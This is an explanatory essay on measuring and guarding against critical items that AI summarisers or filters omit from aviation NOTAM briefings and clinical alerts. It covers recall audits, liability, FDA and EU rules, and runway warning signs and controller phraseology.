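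If only one flight in ten has a critical notice, a filter that hides every notice still loses nothing critical on the other nine, so it meets a guarantee of keeping all critical notices on 90% of flights. The airline must therefore choose the cut-off using only flights that had a critical notice. To label 999 of those, its experts would have to review about 10,000 flights.

Bedi and colleagues adapted these methods to summaries written in new words. The software they tested with clinicians highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. They set it so that, with 95% confidence, it would miss at most 15% of a document's omissions on average. This guarantee requires at least 19 labelled documents, for a reason similar to the rule of three. If a system failed 15% of the time, the chance of 19 successes in a row would be just under 5%.

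The system met its target on all five types of document and highlighted about 90% of the omissions. For short documents, such as X-ray reports, it highlighted just over a quarter of the source. For long documents, it highlighted 62% to 72%, so a doctor would have to reread most of the record. Still, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that the system did not highlight, because the guarantee limits the average share of omissions it misses, and a long document can have many omissions.

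A filter can also perform well on average but poorly in one category. It could lose every notice about volcanic ash and still meet its overall target, because those notices are too rare to affect the result. Bedi and colleagues say that their guarantees don't apply to individual documents or subgroups.

Changing a system after setting it up can make it miss more omissions. When researchers chose the threshold for importance first and then added an untested check for whether the summary already covered a sentence, the average share of omissions that the system failed to highlight rose to between 19% and 50%. An airline could lose the guarantee in the same way if it added its own rule for hiding repeated notices to a properly tested filter.

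The labels are the weakest part because GPT-5 defined the omissions and the smaller GPT-5-mini searched for them, so the two could make the same mistakes. When two clinicians marked the omissions in a small set of consultation notes, the system failed to highlight 6.7% of one clinician's and 21.0% of the other's, meeting the 15% target for only the first.

### What an omission report should contain

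Auditors need to set out their results so that someone else can check them. Here is a specimen for the 10,000 notices, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | 10,000 notices received in one week; filter version and airline settings listed |
| Hidden, by category | 600 on runways; 2,400 on approaches, navigation aids and airspace; 6,000 on other subjects |
| Hidden, by reason | 5,200 outside the flight's route or times; 2,900 with a low relevance score; 900 with an excluded code |
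| Sample | 2,000 hidden notices chosen at random and mixed with all 1,000 shown; readers had the flight plans but not the filter's decisions |
| Misses found | One, with its full source text, the flight it affected and the filter's reason for hiding it |
| Recall | 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 99% |
| Planted notices | 57 of 60 shown; the three failures attached |
| Not covered | Notices that never reached the filter; details lost from summaries of the notices shown |

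Software can easily produce the counts by category and reason for every briefing. Nobody can tell from them whether the filter was right, but a sudden change is a useful warning. If the number of hidden runway notices doubles after an update, someone should read those notices before the next audit.

The full text of each missed item matters as much as the recall figure. Gilbert's order required companies to hand over every relevant document that the sample showed they had missed, unless it was legally privileged, along with a table of all 3,000 judgements. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but a review that missed only near-duplicates could pass with a lower figure, and one that missed important new documents could fail with a higher one. For safety notices, a filter with a recall of 80% would hide 20 of every 100 critical notices, and an airline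 would need to know whether these concerned a closed taxiway with an easy detour or the length of the runway.

If the auditors find no misses, they should report the sample size and the number of misses it can't rule out. A reader could take "No critical notices found among the hidden ones" to mean that there were none. "None found in a sample of 300, so up to 90 could remain" is harder to misread.

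## Who answers for a dropped notice, and safeguards outside the summary

When an audit finds that a filter hid a runway closure, the vendor can correct the filter. But if a crew has already used the runway, under US rules it was the pilot's duty to know about the closure.

The rule, 14 CFR 91.103 (eCFR, *Preflight action*), requires the pilot in command to "become familiar with all available information concerning that flight" before it begins. *By The Book*, a column from the US pilots' association AOPA, calls "all" a "scary word". The rule doesn't specifically tell pilots to get NOTAMs, but AOPA's *Legal Briefing* advises pilots to receive and understand them to comply strictly. A later AOPA column says the wording is deliberately general because preparation varies between pilots, planes and places.

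In a legal letter, the FAA interprets the rule as covering every NOTAM that refers to the pilot's flight path. The letter answers a question about a pilot who reads a runway closure notice, decides that it doesn't match the runway's real condition and takes off anyway. The FAA would investigate that pilot unless there was an emergency. A pilot whose app left out the closure hasn't disregarded anything, so the letter offers little guidance on that case.

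On US airline flights, the dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain for planning the flight. Accident investigators also look beyond these two people. In its report on the Melbourne take-offs, the ATSB listed six safety issues and assigned them to five organisations: the two airlines, Australia's air traffic control service, its aviation regulator and ICAO. The ATSB doesn't apportion blame or liability, but it can get an organisation to change procedures that pilots don't control. If an app had dropped the notice, investigators could have added the app's vendor to the list.

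### Is one tap enough?

The FAA's new NOTAM service supplies data that outside vendors can use to build plain-language and graphical briefings. The agency doesn't plan to write plain-language briefings itself. The service doesn't sort search results by priority. The FAA says it is "up to the users to decide what is and isn't a priority", and it expects vendors to offer tools for this. The FAA's *Pilot's Guide to a Preflight Briefing* (2021), which teaches pilots to brief themselves, also treats outside providers as a normal source of weather information.

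The FAA delivers the notices, the vendor decides how to summarise them, and the pilot is responsible for knowing what the notices contain. Of the three, the pilot has the least chance of finding out how the filter works.

Vendors keep the source text available. ForeFlight calls the original notice authoritative, says its summaries don't fully replace it, and lets pilots open it to check a translation. The company also has a good argument that reading the coded text doesn't guarantee understanding it. A pilot who reads the Portland closure and gets the time zone wrong has seen all the available information but isn't familiar with it. A clear summary could bring that pilot closer to the familiarity the rule demands.

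ForeFlight reminds pilots that they must know all applicable NOTAMs, yet it sells the feature partly on the time it saves. If something goes wrong, the original notice counts as "available" because the pilot could have opened it with one tap. That access may do more to keep the pilot responsible than to protect the pilot.

Checking doesn't have to wipe out the time saved, though. Suppose a briefing has 40 notices, each taking 20 seconds to read in code and 8 seconds as a summary. (These figures are invented.)

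| What the pilot reads | Time |
|---|---|
| All 40 originals | 13 min 20 s |
| All 40 summaries | 5 min 20 s |
| All 40 summaries and 10 originals | 8 min 40 s |
| All 40 summaries and all 40 originals | 18 min 40 s |

The pilot could open up to 24 originals before losing time. The pilot could reasonably open those about runways and skip those about cranes, and an app could help by showing the original by default for runway notices. This works when each notice is translated separately, because every notice then has a summary to tap on. But if a summary of the whole briefing leaves a notice out, the pilot doesn't know which original to open.

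Printing correct information hasn't always protected a vendor. In 1981 a US appeals court upheld a finding that a Las Vegas approach chart made by Jeppesen (now one company with ForeFlight) was defective. The chart's words and figures were correct, but its drawing was misleading about scale. A court might reason the same way about a misleading summary with a correct notice behind it, but the case was about a printed chart and a fatal crash, so it doesn't settle the question.

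I think the tap lets pilots do their duty but doesn't do it for them, and that the vendor still has at least a moral duty to measure what its summaries omit.

### The FDA's test for medical software

Hospital software faces a more specific test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, but the law exempts some decision-support software from its device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains the four conditions:

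1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them.

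The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in tests. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or corrupted data. To avoid information overload, the FDA wants vendors to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available. NOTAM vendors describe their products in a similar way.

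The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug interaction alerts, allergy alerts and software that helps assemble discharge papers, provided they meet the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis or stroke isn't exempt, partly because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. A doctor may see the same interaction alert during a routine appointment or in an emergency.

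The FDA's reasoning about time also applies to pilots, though its rules don't. The Virgin Australia captain at Brisbane had about five minutes to plan a flight with 120 notices. However easy the originals were to open, the captain could hardly have reviewed the basis for a summary independently by the FDA's standard.

The test is much harder to apply to something the software doesn't show. Suppose a filter hides an interaction alert because doctors usually override it. The doctor orders the drug without seeing the alert. The fourth condition covers the basis for "recommendations that such software presents", but in this case the software has presented nothing.

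On a narrow reading, the hidden alert falls outside the test. On a broader reading, letting the order through without an alert amounts to advice that the order is safe, so the doctor would need to be able to see which alerts the filter had hidden and why. The broader reading fits the purpose of the test better, since the FDA warns that people may fail to act "because of not being prompted to do so". But the guidance doesn't adopt it, and its examples of the fourth condition all involve advice that appears on the screen.

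The guidance says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". This could apply if one program summarises a patient's chart and another uses the summary to recommend a treatment, but it doesn't clearly cover a summary that goes straight to a doctor. Test results would help somewhat, since a doctor could learn from them that a filter misses, say, 5% of critical alerts, but not whether it missed one in a particular summary.

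The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. It mentions AI as one possible method of producing a recommendation, but Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

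### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep logs, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency as high-risk, and other medical software can count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. An app that summarises NOTAMs is not on the list, and the Act largely leaves aircraft equipment to aviation law.

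An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, a hospital that wants to know what a filter misses may have to require the figures by contract.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It distinguishes software that assists a person from software that works with a person as a team. It also asks developers to make outputs explainable to the user. A NOTAM summariser would probably count as assistance, if the guidance covers it at all. Explanations have the same limit as the FDA's test, because pilots can't ask for an explanation of a notice they never saw.

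### Safeguards on the screen

Demoting a notice is safer than hiding it, but how much safer depends on whether anyone still reads it. The best evidence for demotion, the Swedish breast screening trial, supports giving low-ranked items a quicker reading, but not leaving them for a reader who may never look. ForeFlight's collapsed lines are closer to a quicker reading than a supplement is.

An airline could also name categories that no filter may hide or demote, such as closures and changes in runway length at the airports a flight will use. Both airlines in the Melbourne incidents now have a similar rule for dispatchers. The ATSB considers both airlines' problems adequately addressed, but it based that judgement on the new procedures, not on a count of notices crews missed afterwards.

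Software can protect a notice only if it recognises that the notice belongs to a protected category. In Rey Orozco and colleagues' test, the model found 94% of closures. An airline could add a plain search for words such as "closed" and "CLSD", and protect any notice that either method finds. If the search missed 10% of closures independently of the model, both would miss only 0.6%. The two would probably share some misses, such as closures with unusual wording, so the true figure would be higher. The list of protected categories also has to stay short, or the protected notices will become another long briefing.

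A count of hidden notices is easy to display. Pilots would soon stop noticing "212 notices hidden", because the number is always large. "3 runway notices hidden at your departure airport" is more useful, since the pilot can read all three in a minute. There is little evidence that counts work. Fu and colleagues found that language models were better at spotting deleted lines when a marker showed each gap, but nobody appears to have run a similar test on pilots. A count of runway notices would also be wrong if the filter had mistaken a runway closure for a parking notice.

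The case against all-clear statements rests mainly on the Bamboo dispatcher's email. A ban like Bamboo's may not be enough. The students in Skitka's study missed many of the events that their aid didn't announce, even though it never gave an all-clear. An empty list of highlighted notices could reassure a pilot in the same way, so the screen should show what the filter checked and what it hid.

### Warnings that bypass the briefing

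Those safeguards all depend on the software that may have made the mistake, but a sign beside the runway or a controller's warning does not. Either can also help a crew that had the notice but forgot it. At Taipei's main airport in 2000, the crew of a Singapore Airlines 747 already knew that a runway was partly closed but tried to take off on it by mistake. The plane hit construction equipment, and 83 of the 179 people aboard died. The airport had put no closure markings at the entrance to that runway, and ICAO's rules didn't require them.

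The ATSB argued for such warnings after Melbourne. The protections there depended mostly on crews reading or listening carefully. Controllers could ask whether a crew had the latest recorded airport broadcast, but a crew could have the right version without noticing the runway length. Some controllers chose to warn crews directly. The airport asked for a change to the standard wording after the first incident, but the request was declined.

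From 27 November 2025, ICAO standards require a new kind of sign, orange with black lettering, where pilots need to know about a temporary change in runway distances. They also recommend adding flashing lights where the signs need to stand out more. Some commenters on the proposal thought existing notices, broadcasts and signs were enough. ICAO replied that crews had missed closures despite them.

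According to ICAO, pilots in European and US trials understood the signs, and there were fewer errors. The ATSB's account of the trials gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Older signs have failed to alert crews. At Changi Airport in Singapore, a crew took off without realising that the runway was shorter than usual, although an illuminated yellow sign read "SHORTENED RUNWAY". The sign had the same colour and lettering as ordinary signs and stood where crews wouldn't expect one. At San Francisco, a flashing X on the closed runway didn't alert the Air Canada crew.

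EASA has doubts about the orange signs too. According to the aviation news site AVI-GO, it has proposed electronic message signs instead for closed or restricted areas, because it thinks the new colour adds complexity for pilots and that unlit signs don't work at night. Both Melbourne take-offs were at night. The airport had considered an electronic sign before the incidents but doubted it would be effective.

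Australia's regulator, CASA, told the Australian Senate in a written answer, *Question on Notice* (2026), that it had drafted rules to match ICAO's and expected them to be in place by the third quarter of 2026. CASA's guidance for airports already had new advice on works that shorten a runway.

Controllers' warnings have changed more quickly. The US introduced its wording in 2011. Australia's air traffic control service, Airservices Australia, proposed three changes after Melbourne, and CASA says all three took effect on 19 March 2026. The final wording, in Airservices Australia's *Phraseology for Use During Temporarily Reduced Runway Length Operations* (2026), is weaker than the proposals in some respects:

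| | US | Australia, proposed | Australia, adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded broadcast | "Warning", runway "has been shortened", with the length | "Caution", reduced length, with the distances | Reduced length, with the NOTAM number |
| Taxi clearance | – | "Caution reduced runway length" | "Reduced TORA" |
| Line-up and take-off clearances | "Shortened" after the runway number | – | – |

TORA is the take-off run available. Crews landing in Australia also get a warning if the threshold has moved or the landing distance is shorter.

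The evidence for the US wording comes from people who helped introduce it. Controllers at Lafayette, Louisiana, told an FAA advisory council that pilots often responded by asking which end of the runway was shorter and by how much. These pilots said they hadn't known about the change until they heard the word "shortened". The council heard similar accounts from San Francisco. This is good evidence that the warning reaches some crews who missed the notice, but it doesn't show what share. The ATSB points out that successes are hard to count because there is no accident to investigate.

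A rough estimate for Melbourne's shortened runway is one overrun a month. If a controller's warning had alerted nine in ten of the crews involved, a figure invented for illustration, there would have been one overrun in about ten months of nightly works.

The Australian warning comes with the taxi clearance, which gives a crew time to stop and recalculate. The Bamboo crew were already lined up, with another plane approaching behind them, when the controller asked about the broadcast. The US warning comes at that late stage but directly states what has changed, and an airport could use both warnings.

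ATSB chief commissioner Angus Mitchell welcomed the Australian changes as a layer of protection that was missing in 2023, according to Australian Flying's *Safety Actions implemented after Melbourne Runway Excursion Incidents*. The ATSB has also recommended that ICAO review its standards for controllers, and ATSB (2025) lists the issue as open.

The new Australian broadcast gives pilots a NOTAM number instead of a mandatory distance, so they have to look up the notice in their briefing, even if their app has hidden it. Apps should therefore let pilots search for any notice by number, including hidden ones, and should show the original text first.

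Hospitals also need a second check that is independent of the filter. Pharmacists who review only the alerts that doctors overrode won't see an alert that the filter hid. They would have to review the full list of alerts, at least for the most dangerous drug combinations.

Direct warnings can't cover every hazard, because pilots would start to ignore the warnings if controllers read out every closed taxiway and failed light. The FAA also advises airports to use its orange signs "judiciously". It makes sense to reserve these warnings for hazards that could destroy a plane.

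An airport can sometimes remove the hazard instead. CASA says that after the second incident, Melbourne closed the runway completely to finish its works. This disrupts more flights, but crews no longer have to know how much of the runway is available. They still depend on the controller knowing that it is closed, and that safeguard failed at Denver in 2001.
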